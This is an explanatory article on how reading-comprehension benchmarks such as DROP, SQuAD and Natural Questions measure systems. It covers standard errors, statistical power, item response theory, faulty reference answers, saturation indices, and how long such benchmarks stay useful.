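Each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If a system can answer a share p of all possible questions, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, so the score's standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n).

If systems A and B each answer their own set of n questions, luck in one draw has no effect on the other, and the variances add up:

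SE of the difference = √((p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / n)

On a leaderboard, both systems answer the same questions, so much of the luck cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Let u be the share of questions that only A gets right, and v the share that only B gets right. Each question adds 1, −1 or 0 to A's lead. The average lead is u − v, and its standard error is

SE of the difference = √((u + v − (u − v)²) / n)

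The more often the systems agree, the smaller this error becomes.

Suppose system A scores 92 percent on DROP and system B scores 90 percent, and that these scores are accuracies. The systems might disagree on 6 percent of the questions, with A alone right on 4 percent and B alone right on 2 percent. Or they might disagree on 10 percent, with A alone right on 6 percent and B alone right on 4 percent. The table compares DROP's full test set with a sample of 1,000 questions.

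| Standard error, in points | 9,622 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| A's score of 92% | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| B's score of 90% | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Difference, separate questions | 0.41 | 1.28 |
| Difference, same questions, 10% disagreement | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Difference, same questions, 6% disagreement | 0.25 | 0.77 |

Researchers usually call a lead statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance in about 5 percent of comparisons between equally good systems. On the full test set, A's two-point lead is well above that threshold in every row. On 1,000 questions, the two scores alone aren't enough to determine whether the lead is significant, because it is 1.6 standard errors if the systems answered separate questions, 2.0 if they answered the same questions and disagreed on 10 percent of them, and 2.6 if they disagreed on 6 percent.

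These formulas assume independent questions, but DROP's 9,622 test questions cover only 588 passages, about 16 questions per passage, according to Dua and colleagues. A system that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. If results on questions about the same passage had a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the variance would be about 2.5 times as large, as if the test had only about 3,800 independent questions. The standard error would rise from 0.25 to 0.40. A two-point lead would still be significant, but the OPERA ensemble's 0.7-point lead over the QDGAT ensemble would not.

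### Which gains can common test sets detect?

A test can also miss a real difference. Card, Henderson and colleagues studied this risk for common language benchmarks in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). The power of a comparison is the probability that it will find a real difference of a given size significant, and researchers often want at least 80 percent. If A truly leads by two points, a comparison on 1,000 questions has a power of about 74 percent when the systems disagree on 6 percent of questions, but only about 50 percent when they disagree on 10 percent.

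Card and colleagues estimate power by simulation. They assume a true difference between two systems and a rate of agreement, simulate many test results, and count how often a significance test detects the difference. The test is McNemar's, which counts only the questions that exactly one system got right. If system A alone is right on 40 questions and system B alone on 20, the statistic is (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20), or about 6.7. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

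The estimates for May 2020 give the smallest gain over the best system that each test set could detect with 80 percent power. All the test sets except SQuAD 2.0 belong to GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor.

| Test set | Questions | Average claimed gain | Smallest detectable gain | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 1.72 | 5.26 | 94.5 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 0.63 | 1.62 | 92.0 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 97.2 |
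| QNLI | 5,463 | 1.31 | 0.55 | 97.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 2.23 | 0.56 | 90.7 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 91.0 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed gain was too small to detect reliably. SST-2 could detect smaller gains than MRPC with almost the same number of questions, probably because two systems that both score near 97 percent can disagree on only a few questions. The average gain on SQuAD 2.0 looks easily large enough to detect, but it overstates the usual gain because it comes from leaderboard entries that Card and colleagues had selected for being significant improvements.

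One study found that most of the papers it examined reported no significance test. It estimated that only 46 percent of the comparisons had enough statistical power, and that about half would have been significant. Small test sets also tend to exaggerate the gains that reach significance, because a small true gain is significant only when the sample happens to inflate it.

Card and colleagues did not include DROP, but the same reasoning gives a rough figure for the smallest gain that can be reliably detected on it. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the true gain must be about 2.8 standard errors. If two systems disagree on 6 percent of questions, that is 0.7 points on DROP's full test set, or 1.1 after allowing for questions that share a passage. Many of the improvements published after 2019 were about that size or smaller.

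### What does each question contribute?

An average score gives every question the same weight, although some questions reveal much more about a system than others. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the ability of each system and the properties of each question together, from a table of who got what right. In a common version of the model, the probability that a system of ability θ answers a question correctly is

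P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability rises as ability passes b. The guessing parameter c is the chance that a very weak system gets the question right. It is usually close to zero when the answer is a span of text.

Take two questions with a = 2 and c = 0, an easy one with b = −2 and a hard one with b = 1.5. Four systems would have these chances of success:

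| System's ability | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 27% | 0.03% |
| −1.5 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 27% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 73% |

The easy question separates the two weak systems by 46 points and the two strong ones by less than a point, and the hard question does the reverse. If there is no guessing, a question's information about a system's ability is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the system has an even chance of answering correctly. For the strongest system here, the hard question is nearly 600 times as informative as the easy one.

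Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build a similar idea into an economic model of benchmarks. In their model, a question is most useful when its difficulty is near the ability of the best systems, and it becomes less useful as developers and their models are exposed to it. They conclude that as systems improve, the useful information in a fixed benchmark becomes concentrated in its hardest questions, but this holds only if those questions are sound.

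### Testing the idea on SQuAD

In 2021, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, fitted such models to the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard. They had the results of 161 systems on 11,873 development questions, about 1.9 million responses in all. Their fullest single-ability model leaves out guessing and adds a ceiling λ for each question:

P(correct) = λ / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

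If a question's λ is 0.4, even a perfect reader has only a 40 percent chance of getting credit for it, perhaps because the reference answer is one of several reasonable ones. The model's estimate of λ was below 0.44 for about one question in twenty.

Rodriguez and colleagues drew two separate samples of questions and checked whether the systems ranked in the same order on both. Rankings by estimated ability agreed more closely than rankings by accuracy, especially for small samples. The advantage disappeared when they used all the questions, with a Kendall's τ between the development and test rankings of 0.953 for exact match and 0.950 for ability. Estimating ability is therefore most useful when annotation is expensive and the test has to be short.

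They also tried choosing a small set of questions that would rank new systems well. Picking the questions that best separated strong systems from weak ones worked better than picking at random, but picking the hardest ones worked worse. One likely reason is that on a mature benchmark, many of the questions that nearly every system gets wrong are faulty.

Several of their examples fit this explanation. One question asks for two types of Turing machine. The passage lists six, the reference answer names two of them, and no system matched that answer. Another asks what reform followed the Nice Treaty, and the reference answer is 16 words long. Only one of the 161 systems reproduced it exactly, although the systems' average F1 was 0.55. By contrast, a question about whom the Normans joined in Anatolia separated the systems well. The answer is "Turkish forces", but the passage also mentions the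 Armenian state, which misled some systems.

A negative value of a is a warning sign because it means weaker systems do better on the question than stronger ones. The most extreme case was "Why did the demand for rentals decrease?" The passage describes a fall in the number of good rental homes and never mentions a fall in demand. Rodriguez and colleagues inspected 60 questions, ten from each of six groups, and found many more errors among those with negative discrimination. The sample is small, and the three people who labeled the questions agreed only modestly (0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

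### NewsQA and Natural Questions among 29 datasets

In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) placed questions from 29 datasets, including NewsQA and the MRQA version of Natural Questions, on a single scale. They trained 18 transformers and saved each at five stages of fine-tuning, from 1 percent of the planned steps to the best version, which gave 90 sets of answers. To estimate how useful a question would be for comparing slightly better models, they measured how steeply the chance of a correct answer rose with ability at the level of the best model, ALBERT-xxlarge. A slope near zero means that further improvement would barely change that chance.

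By this measure, Quoref, HellaSwag (which asks for the most plausible continuation of a story) and MC-TACO (about the timing of events) had the most room left. SNLI, MNLI and CommitmentBank, which test whether one sentence follows from another, were largely saturated. NewsQA and Natural Questions were in neither group. They and the other span-selection datasets had the highest discrimination, though Vania and colleagues note that this may reflect the large number of possible spans rather than a better test of understanding.

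NewsQA was also among the five most difficult datasets, even though RoBERTa-large scored 57.8 EM on it, 11.3 points above the human score. For about 16 percent of NewsQA questions, no model gave the correct answer at any stage of training, a much larger share than on any other dataset. These questions don't help rank the models. Some may be hard but fair, but many probably have reference answers whose exact span is nearly impossible to predict, since people often disagreed about where NewsQA answers begin and end.

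### How faulty answers lower the ceiling

Let e be the share of questions with a faulty reference. A system that answers a share A of the sound questions correctly, and happens to match a share g of the faulty references, will score

score = (1 − e)A + eg

If a fraction e of the reference answers are faulty and a perfect reader never matches them, it scores 1 − e. Faulty references also shrink real differences between systems. Suppose 15 percent of the references are faulty and one system leads another by two points on the sound questions. If both match the faulty references equally often, the overall lead is 1.7 points. If the weaker system's match rate on the faulty references is 11 points higher, perhaps because it learned the annotators' habits in training, the lead falls to 0.05 points. A larger test set would measure this misleading difference more precisely but wouldn't correct it.

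In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of faulty questions in 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one appeared to get wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions.

| | DROP | SQuAD 2.0 |
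|---|---|---|
| Questions sampled | 250 | 250 |
| Removed | 41 | 86 |
| Corrected | 6 | 4 |
| Share removed or corrected | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Questions in the clean set | 209 | 164 |
| Share of model errors due to the benchmark | 77% | 82% |

With samples this small, the shares of faulty items have standard errors of about 2.5 percentage points for DROP and 3 for SQuAD 2.0. SQuAD 2.0's share is high partly because crowdworkers had to invent questions that the passage could not answer. One crowdworker wrote "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" by changing "is" to "isn't" in an older question.

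The method misses any error that all the models shared with the reference answer, so Vendrow and colleagues treat their counts as minimums. But the researchers also had to judge whether a question was ambiguous or merely difficult, and if they removed some fair but difficult questions, the clean set overstates the models' accuracy. They later revised the DROP part on February 26, 2025, according to the file history of Hugging Face's *platinum-bench* (2025), so the current files may give slightly different counts.

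### How much of DROP's gap is the models' fault?

On the 209 clean DROP questions, OpenAI's o1 made no errors at its high reasoning setting. GPT-4o (November 2024) and DeepSeek-V3 each made three, and half of the 24 models tested made five or fewer, an error rate of at most 2.4 percent. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out a small error rate, because a model with a true error rate of 1.4 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of answering all 209 questions correctly.

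The models averaged 6.6 errors on the clean set. If faulty questions caused 77 percent of their errors on the original sample, the models averaged about 29 errors there, about 22 of them on faulty questions. They therefore still got credit on roughly half of the 47 faulty questions. This is how systems can score above 81 percent on a test in which nearly 19 percent of the questions are faulty.

The best DROP score on record in mid-2026, an F1 of 92.2, is 7.8 points short of 100. If the system behind it makes mistakes on sound questions about as often as the better models of early 2025 did, those mistakes account for only two or three of the missing points. Most of the rest would come from faulty questions and from correct answers that lose points because they are in an unexpected form. This estimate is rough because Vendrow and colleagues scored the original questions with a language model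 that accepted equivalents such as "five" for "5", while DROP's official program compares words and numbers.

DROP's creators scored 96.4 on it, so people don't necessarily lose points on a faulty question. Careful people who know the benchmark's conventions can often guess which of several defensible answers the annotators chose. Part of the 4.2-point gap between the best system and people may therefore reflect knowledge of those conventions rather than better reading.

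A model with a nearly perfect average can still have a serious weakness. Gemini 1.5 Pro made only seven errors on the clean DROP set. But when Vendrow and colleagues generated new questions asking which of two events happened second, it named the first event more than 85 percent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small did the same, while some models had no trouble with the format. A random sample of 209 DROP questions contains too few of this type for this failure to affect the score much.

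### Weaker models are still easy to rank

Because o1 made no errors on the clean DROP set, it was right every time it disagreed with another model. If two models were equally good, the probability that all their disagreements would favor the same one is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3 percent, for six disagreements and about 6 percent for five. The clean set therefore can't reliably separate o1 from the 11 entries with two to five errors, one of which is o1 itself at a lower reasoning setting. It does separate o1 from the 12 models with six or more. GPT-4o mini made 13 errors and Mistral Small made 25, so models of that strength still have plenty of room to improve on these questions.

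Vania and colleagues' results show a much wider spread among models with less pretraining. The table gives exact-match scores on the validation sets. They trained three variants for each of the first four rows, and the scores shown are for the first variant.

| Model | Words of pretraining text | NewsQA | Natural Questions, MRQA version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small RoBERTa | 1 million | 6.5 | 41.0 |
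| RoBERTa-base design | 10 million | 29.1 | 52.9 |
| RoBERTa-base design | 100 million | 36.2 | 59.0 |
| RoBERTa-base design | 1 billion | 40.4 | 62.1 |
| BERT-base | 3.3 billion | 48.0 | 66.1 |
| BERT-large | 3.3 billion | 53.5 | 67.3 |

Going from 10 million to 100 million words raised both scores by at least six points, far more than sampling error on more than 4,000 questions could explain. On Natural Questions, BERT-large was only 1.2 points ahead of BERT-base. NewsQA separates the weakest models especially well because they almost never find the exact span. In the MRQA version, the passages are short enough that even the smallest model gets four questions in ten right.

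How builders choose a benchmark's questions also affects which systems it can rank. ReCoRD's builders removed every question that SAN, an attention-based reader that scores about 76 EM on SQuAD, could answer. Liu and colleagues found that ReCoRD and SQuAD rank systems stronger than SAN in much the same order, but rank weaker ones differently. Filtering against a particular system can therefore make a benchmark harder for strong systems but less useful for comparing weak ones.

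DROP's continued use in research on small models fits this pattern. In the February 2026 results, Qwen3-4B gained four points with PerCE training. If those results cover all 9,536 development questions, the gain has a standard error of at most about 0.7 points. This estimate treats the scores as accuracies and the questions as independent. The gain is nearly six times its standard error, so DROP could still detect a much smaller improvement in a model of this size.

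## How long do such benchmarks last, and what extends their life?

How long a benchmark lasts depends on whether its life ends when systems match the human score or when record scores stop rising. No known system has matched DROP's human score in more than seven years, but record scores on its hidden test have shown no clear rise since the first 18 months. Systems matched the human score on SQuAD 2.0 ten months after its release, and teams kept setting records on it for another two years. Benchmark builders have proposed several ways to extend a benchmark's life. On these datasets, hiding the test answers did not slow the rise in scores, and filtering questions against an existing model probably added months rather than years.

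### Three clocks

A benchmark's useful life can end in at least three ways. Each gives a clock that starts at release:

- The parity clock stops when a published system first reaches the human score. The dates below use F1 unless they say otherwise.
- The separation clock stops at the last clear record, meaning the last new best score that beat the old one by more than the test can reliably detect. After that, each new leader is statistically tied with the one before it.
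- The reporting clock stops with the last known score from the developers of a leading system.

A stopped separation clock does not prove saturation, which also requires scores near the benchmark's ceiling. It may mean only stagnation.

Card and colleagues estimate that a new record on SQuAD 2.0 must beat the old one by about 0.56 points of EM to be clear. On DROP, the threshold is roughly 0.7 to 1.1 points. The original SQuAD 1.1 has a test set about as large as SQuAD 2.0's, so 0.56 is a fair threshold there too.

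### The two editions of SQuAD

In 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues published a baseline of 51.0 F1 for SQuAD and a human score of 86.8. Stanford's leaderboard lists a higher human score, 91.2 F1 and 82.3 exact match (EM), so the date when systems matched people depends on which score is used. By March 6, 2018, an ensemble of QANet models had reached 82.7 EM and 89.0 F1, above the leaderboard's human EM and the 2016 paper's human F1. On September 9, Microsoft Research Asia's nlnet ensemble came within 0.02 points of the leaderboard's human F1. A new version passed it on September 26 with 91.7, nine days before Google's entry for BERT. On SQuAD, as on NewsQA, systems passed people in exact match before F1.

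BERT then raised the record to 93.2 F1, and XLNet raised it to 95.1 in May 2019. In EM, XLNet beat the previous record by 2.5 points, but the next two records, in April 2020 and July 2021, added only 0.3 and 0.4. The five best entries range from 89.6 to 90.6 EM, so the test could still separate the best system from the fifth best when teams stopped improving on the record.

Stanford tried to make the task harder in SQuAD 2.0 by adding more than 50,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote to look answerable but that the passage does not answer. The earliest leaderboard entries date from May 30, 2018, when the best baseline scored 66.3 F1 against a human score of 89.5. The record rose 11.7 points over the next five months, reaching 78.0 by November 5. The first entry built on BERT arrived the next day, and by November 16 the record had risen another 7.3 points to 85.3.

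An ensemble built on BERT reached parity with human performance on March 20, 2019, though its lead of 0.02 points was effectively a tie. The first lead of more than a point came in July. The harder edition took 10 months to reach parity, while the original took 27. Pretrained transformers arrived less than six months after the harder edition's release, and the gap between its first baseline and human performance was smaller, at 23 points instead of 36.

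The last clear record on SQuAD 2.0 came on September 18, 2019, when an ensemble of ALBERT models beat the previous best EM by 1.1 points. Seven more records followed up to June 2021, none by more than 0.27 points. Together they added 1.2 points, a large enough gain to detect on this test, so the 2021 leader was probably better than the ALBERT ensemble, although no single step between them was clear. By May 2024 nobody had beaten the June 2021 record, and the latest entries, from September 2023, scored 87.0 F1 or less.

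### Five benchmarks compared

The table gives the time from release to the point at which each clock stopped.

| Benchmark | Released | Human parity | Last clear record | Last known leading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 27 months | 35 months | 61 months |
| NewsQA | November 2016 | about 4 years | still rising | about 4 years |
| SQuAD 2.0 | May 2018 | 10 months | 16 months | 36 months |
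| Natural Questions, long answers | January 2019 | 10 months (single annotator) | still rising | 28 months |
| DROP | March 2019 | not reached | 18 months | 69 months |

A benchmark is "still rising" if its latest published record beat the previous one by a clear margin. CogLTX beat the previous best score on NewsQA by 3.8 points, and Poolingformer beat the previous best on the long answers of Natural Questions by 2.0. Researchers stopped publishing leading scores on both benchmarks before the top scores were close together.

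The ranking of benchmarks by lifespan varies considerably with the clock used. DROP lasted longest by the parity and reporting clocks, but its separation clock stopped only two months later than SQuAD 2.0's. Natural Questions tied for reaching parity fastest and was reported for the shortest time, yet its best long-answer scores never became hard to tell apart.

Much of the variation in the parity column comes from the human scores. If Natural Questions were judged against the super-annotator instead of a single annotator, its entry would change from 10 months to "not reached". NewsQA took four years partly because few teams tested pretrained models on the original data. On the MRQA version, SpanBERT passed the same human score after 32 months.

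DROP is the only one of these benchmarks that seems to have started separating the top systems again. The specialized systems of 2020 to 2022 ended in a near tie, but the best F1 on record in 2026 was 92.2, about three points higher. Even allowing for the different conditions, a new kind of model seems to have ended the stagnation. The same might have happened with SQuAD 2.0 if the developers of large language models had competed for its top places, but all its record holders date from 2021 or earlier.

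How long developers keep reporting scores on a benchmark depends on what counts as the same benchmark. New leading scores on the original Natural Questions task stopped appearing in 2021, but developers still published scores on NQ-open in 2025. Small-model developers kept using DROP after the leading laboratories had mostly stopped.

Esposito and Zhang cite a finding that systems passed the human score on SuperGLUE within 18 months of its introduction. SuperGLUE therefore lasted longer than SQuAD 2.0 but not as long as the original SQuAD.

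### Is a benchmark finished at 80 percent?

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott and colleagues found that saturation was common among the many benchmarks they surveyed. Akhtar and colleagues cite the study for a pattern of rapid early gains followed by a plateau, but object that it does not define saturation numerically or analyze its causes.

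*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has reached 80 percent accuracy. By that rule, 27 of the 52 benchmarks it covers were saturated, based on the scores the companies published for their own models. Fifteen of the other 25 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from before 2023. The paper says models had already passed nearly all benchmarks released before 2025, but this is an overstatement, because ten of those were still below 80 percent.

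The 80 percent threshold gives odd results on the reading benchmarks. In August 2019, MTMSN scored 80.5 F1 on DROP's development set and 79.9 on its hidden test set. If F1 stands in for accuracy, DROP was saturated after five months on the development set but not on the hidden test set. Later systems scored nine points higher on the hidden test set.

The score at which a benchmark counts as solved can also be set too high. Humans scored 69.4 F1 on NewsQA, and the super-annotator scored 75.7 on the short answers of Natural Questions. On NQ-open, outdated reference answers and strict matching may keep even an excellent system below 80. A system could therefore outperform people on all of these tests without any of them counting as solved.

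*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, argues that saturation depends on how closely the scores of a particular group of models cluster under a stated procedure and on how large the uncertainty is, so no raw score threshold can serve as a universal test. It cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

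Deveci and Ataman's observations about reporting are more reliable than their threshold. They found that once a company's models scored highly on a benchmark, the company tended to report it less or drop it in later announcements. After 2023, the three companies adopted many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and tool use, but none in reading comprehension. When leading developers stopped reporting tests such as DROP, they mostly did not replace them with harder reading tests. The paper suggests that commercial uses may have influenced which benchmarks they chose, so the fact that developers stopped reporting a test does not by itself show that it had stopped working.

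### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues replace the threshold with an index based on the five best scores. Let s₁ be the best score and s₅ the fifth best, both as fractions. The paper first estimates the noise in the difference between them:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff)

It then divides the difference by the noise and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

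S = e^(−R²)

If all five systems tie, R is 0 and the index S is 1. As the scores spread out beyond the noise, S falls toward 0. The paper calls saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. An S of 0.7 corresponds to an R of about 0.6, so saturation is high when the gap between the best and fifth-best systems is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

Akhtar and colleagues set n_eff, the "effective" number of questions, to n^α with α = 0.5, which is the square root of the number of questions n. The usual choice is n itself, perhaps reduced a little because some questions share a passage. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen test questions to several hundred thousand, and they wanted to prevent the largest tests from having almost no noise and therefore almost no chance of counting as saturated.

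Suppose the best score on DROP is 92 percent and the fifth best is 90. The two variance terms, 0.0736 and 0.0900, add up to 0.1636. The square root of DROP's 9,622 test questions is about 98, so SE is √(0.1636 / 98), or 0.041. R is then 0.02 / 0.041, or 0.49, and S is e^(−0.24), or 0.79. DROP would be highly saturated on the paper's scale.

With all 9,622 questions, SE is 0.0041, R is 4.85 and S is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, so the same pair of scores shows no saturation. The table repeats the calculation for published scores, treating DROP's F1 as accuracy.

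| Best and fifth-best scores | Questions | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard: 90.9 and 90.7 EM | 8,862 | 0.996 | 0.70 |
| SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard: 90.6 and 89.6 EM | about 9,500 | 0.95 | 0.006 |
| DROP, invented scores: 92 and 90 | 9,622 | 0.79 | almost 0 |
| DROP, systems described in papers: 89.1 and 84.8 F1 | 9,622 | 0.45 | almost 0 |

Only SQuAD 2.0 looks crowded by both methods. The right-hand column comes closer to showing whether the test can distinguish two systems, which is what a developer would want to know. Even that column overstates the noise somewhat, because the formula treats the systems as if they had answered separate sets of questions.

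The choice of α matters less for ranking benchmarks. When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, the old and new orders had a rank correlation of 0.92. But only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of the paper's five, although most of the others moved only to a neighboring one. The index therefore ranks benchmarks by how crowded they are reasonably well, but is unreliable for counting how many are saturated.

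The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated collection of tasks, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models scored only about 79 percent. Akhtar and colleagues recognize this and describe LiveBench as stagnant.

### What the 60 benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues drew most of their 60 text benchmarks from those that appeared in at least five of 61 reports released by major developers between January 2022 and November 2025. They added some widely cited benchmarks and others that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark. The sample includes DROP, Natural Questions, SQuAD 2.0 and the conversational question-answering benchmark QuAC, but not NewsQA or CoQA, another conversational benchmark.

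Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant. If each group contained about 20 benchmarks, the difference of 12 percentage points would have a standard error of about 16.

The paper nevertheless names age as one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression on many benchmark properties. The effect of age is hard to judge because the sample includes only benchmarks with reasonably current scores from several models, so old tests that developers had abandoned were likely to be left out. If developers abandoned those tests because the scores had bunched together, the sample understates how often old benchmarks saturate.

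The other consistent predictor was size, with larger test sets having lower indices. This is partly because the formula includes the number of questions. For example, the invented DROP scores of 92 and 90 percent give an index of 0.79 on 9,622 questions and would give 0.93 on 1,000. The number of citations no longer predicted saturation once the researchers accounted for age, and tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests.

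Akhtar and colleagues think a saturated benchmark has served its purpose if scores bunch together because systems have mastered the task. The clean DROP questions come close to this, since OpenAI's o1 answered all 209 correctly. In slides for the paper, Akhtar and colleagues call saturation on a test with known flaws the worst case, because it makes people falsely confident that they know what systems can do. NQ-open is closer to that case, because language models' scores leveled off near 40 while exact match was rejecting many correct answers.

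### Does hiding the test answers help?

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with private test data. They present this as evidence against the common safeguard of keeping test data private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private (another version of the paper counts eight). Even if none of the four had been saturated, the difference would not have been significant at the usual 5 percent level. There would be a 7 percent chance of that result if private benchmarks saturated at the same rate as the whole sample.

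There is also no sign in the reading benchmarks that hiding test answers slows progress. Natural Questions and both editions of SQuAD had hidden test answers, and systems reached parity on all three sooner than on NewsQA, where researchers could score their own systems on the test set. The five benchmarks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of hiding answers. But there is little reason to expect an effect, because a team with tens of thousands of public training questions can learn nearly everything about a test except its answers.

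Hidden answers also kept the scores a reliable measure of how well models handled new questions. When Miller and colleagues tested old SQuAD entries on new Wikipedia questions, scores barely fell, even after four years of submissions. That result would have been much less likely without a hidden test set.

A hidden test set protects a benchmark only while someone keeps running it and people use it. Language model developers seem to have mostly used DROP's public development questions instead of its hidden test, and Ai2 stopped accepting entries for the hidden test in 2025.

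Esposito and Zhang distinguish between publishing a benchmark's questions and publishing its procedures, which benchmark builders often treat as the same kind of openness. Developers can train on published questions, which makes the test less informative. Publishing the procedures, such as how the builders chose and checked the questions, lets outsiders judge the test without giving away its contents. Esposito and Zhang recommend protected pools of questions that an independent body keeps renewing. DROP came fairly close to this, with public rules and hidden answers, but nobody renewed the questions.

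### Would larger tests have lasted longer?

More questions would make smaller gains detectable, but the number needed rises quickly. On SQuAD 2.0, the seven records after the last clear one added an average of 0.17 points of EM each, while the test can reliably detect a gain of about 0.56. Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, detecting a gain of 0.17 would take about eleven times as many test questions, or more than 90,000. The whole SQuAD dataset has roughly that many answerable questions.

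On DROP, the 0.7-point gain from QDGAT to OPERA was too small to be clear if results for questions on the same passage are related, because that raises the smallest detectable gain to about 1.1 points. A test with about 1,450 passages, roughly 2.5 times the existing 588, would have been enough to detect it. Adding more questions to the existing passages would have helped less.

A larger test of the same kind would also have contained the same share of faulty reference answers, and by 2025 these answers caused most of the leading models' errors on DROP. Larger tests are therefore most useful in the middle of a benchmark's life, when systems still make many real mistakes but the gains from one system to the next have become small.

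### Do expert writers help?

Akhtar and colleagues found that, in their sample of 60 benchmarks, expert-written ones were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. They compared 24 expert-written benchmarks with 18 crowdsourced ones. The crowdsourced benchmarks were also older on average, and it is difficult to separate the effect of age from that of authorship in a sample this small. Their abstract's claim that expert writing affects resistance to saturation is stronger than this evidence allows.

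None of the three benchmarks has expert-written questions, so none directly tests whether such questions make a benchmark last longer. Gardner and colleagues had experts edit 947 DROP questions, which is the closest thing to an experiment. MTMSN, a 2019 system, scored 25.7 points lower on the edited questions than on the original test, so the editing created much more room for improvement, at least for that system. Nobody seems to have tracked how quickly later systems closed the gap.

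Correcting a benchmark can also shorten its life. Vendrow and colleagues fixed errors in DROP, which removed most of the apparent room for improvement.

Esposito and Zhang argue that expert-written tests will become steadily more expensive. In their model, the usefulness of a question is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best systems, and z is the degree to which developers or their models have already been exposed to it. The function φ is highest when θ equals c. A question that is half exposed (z = 0.5) loses half its value, and one that is far too easy loses nearly all of it. Builders must therefore keep writing questions at difficulty c, and the cost of each new question rises with the ability of the systems.

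The paper assumes that this cost rises ever more steeply, so its model is not evidence that it does. The supporting data, on more than a thousand professionals, come from micro1, a platform for such expert work. The argument also fits some subjects better than others. A hard chemistry question may need a chemist to write it, but most adults can follow a report of a football game. For reading tests, careful checking is more likely to be scarce than specialist knowledge.

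The same model could explain why nobody maintained these datasets. A private builder receives only part of the value that a good test creates for its users, and so spends less on upkeep than would be best for them as a group. This explanation is plausible for NewsQA and DROP, whose creators published a paper and a dataset and had little to gain from years of repairs.

### Did filtering against BiDAF buy time for DROP?

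DROP's crowdworkers could submit only questions that the BiDAF model got wrong. If this filter made the benchmark last longer, the effect should appear in the questions whose answer is a span of text from the passage. The filter removed few of the other questions, because BiDAF could only answer with text from the passage.

The filter may be one reason BERT-base did no better than the best attention readers on the span questions in the MRQA version. But SpanBERT-large, which appeared four months after DROP, did far better on the same questions. Any delay the filter caused for the leading systems was therefore over by the summer of 2019.

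Another sign that the filter gave little protection is that BiDAF answered 51.4 percent of the remaining questions exactly when Liu and colleagues trained it again for their comparison. The filter had excluded only questions that one copy of BiDAF, trained on SQuAD, could answer.

DROP's need for arithmetic held systems back a little longer, but researchers built modules to handle it within five months. Since then, systems have fallen short of human parity mostly because the human score is so high, at 96.4. DROP's creators set that score by answering the questions themselves. If DROP had instead reported a crowdworker score of, say, 88, the QDGAT ensemble would have passed it in September 2020, 18 months after the benchmark's release.

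SQuAD 2.0 used people rather than a model to write misleading questions, and systems matched human performance on it in ten months. In both cases the builders made the questions hard for the systems of the day, and pretraining then produced more capable ones.

### Collecting new questions as systems improve

A filter could last longer if builders kept replacing the model it uses. Kiela and colleagues proposed this in *Dynabench* (2021), a platform that keeps collecting questions designed to defeat current models, in effect repeating DROP's procedure in rounds. Akhtar and colleagues recommend making such updates, rotating hidden questions, and setting a rule in advance for when to revise or retire a test.

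Their own case studies give mixed support. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, both add new material, with indices of 0.99 and 0.77. Humanity's Last Exam, a fixed set of expert-written questions, has an index of 0.22, with 11.4 points between the best and fifth-best models. But it was one of the newest benchmarks in the sample, so its low index may not last. New questions prevent models from memorizing answers, but they spread out the leading models' scores only if they are harder for some of those models than for others.

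Renewing a benchmark with new questions makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. If a system scores 80 on one round and its successor scores 60 on the next, the drop may reflect harder questions, a weaker system or both. Builders can solve this by keeping some questions from each round in the next, or by testing older systems on the new questions, as Miller and colleagues did with SQuAD. Retesting requires working copies of the old systems. Stanford had them because it asked teams to submit code, but builders can't retest a system if its developers published only a score or have withdrawn it.
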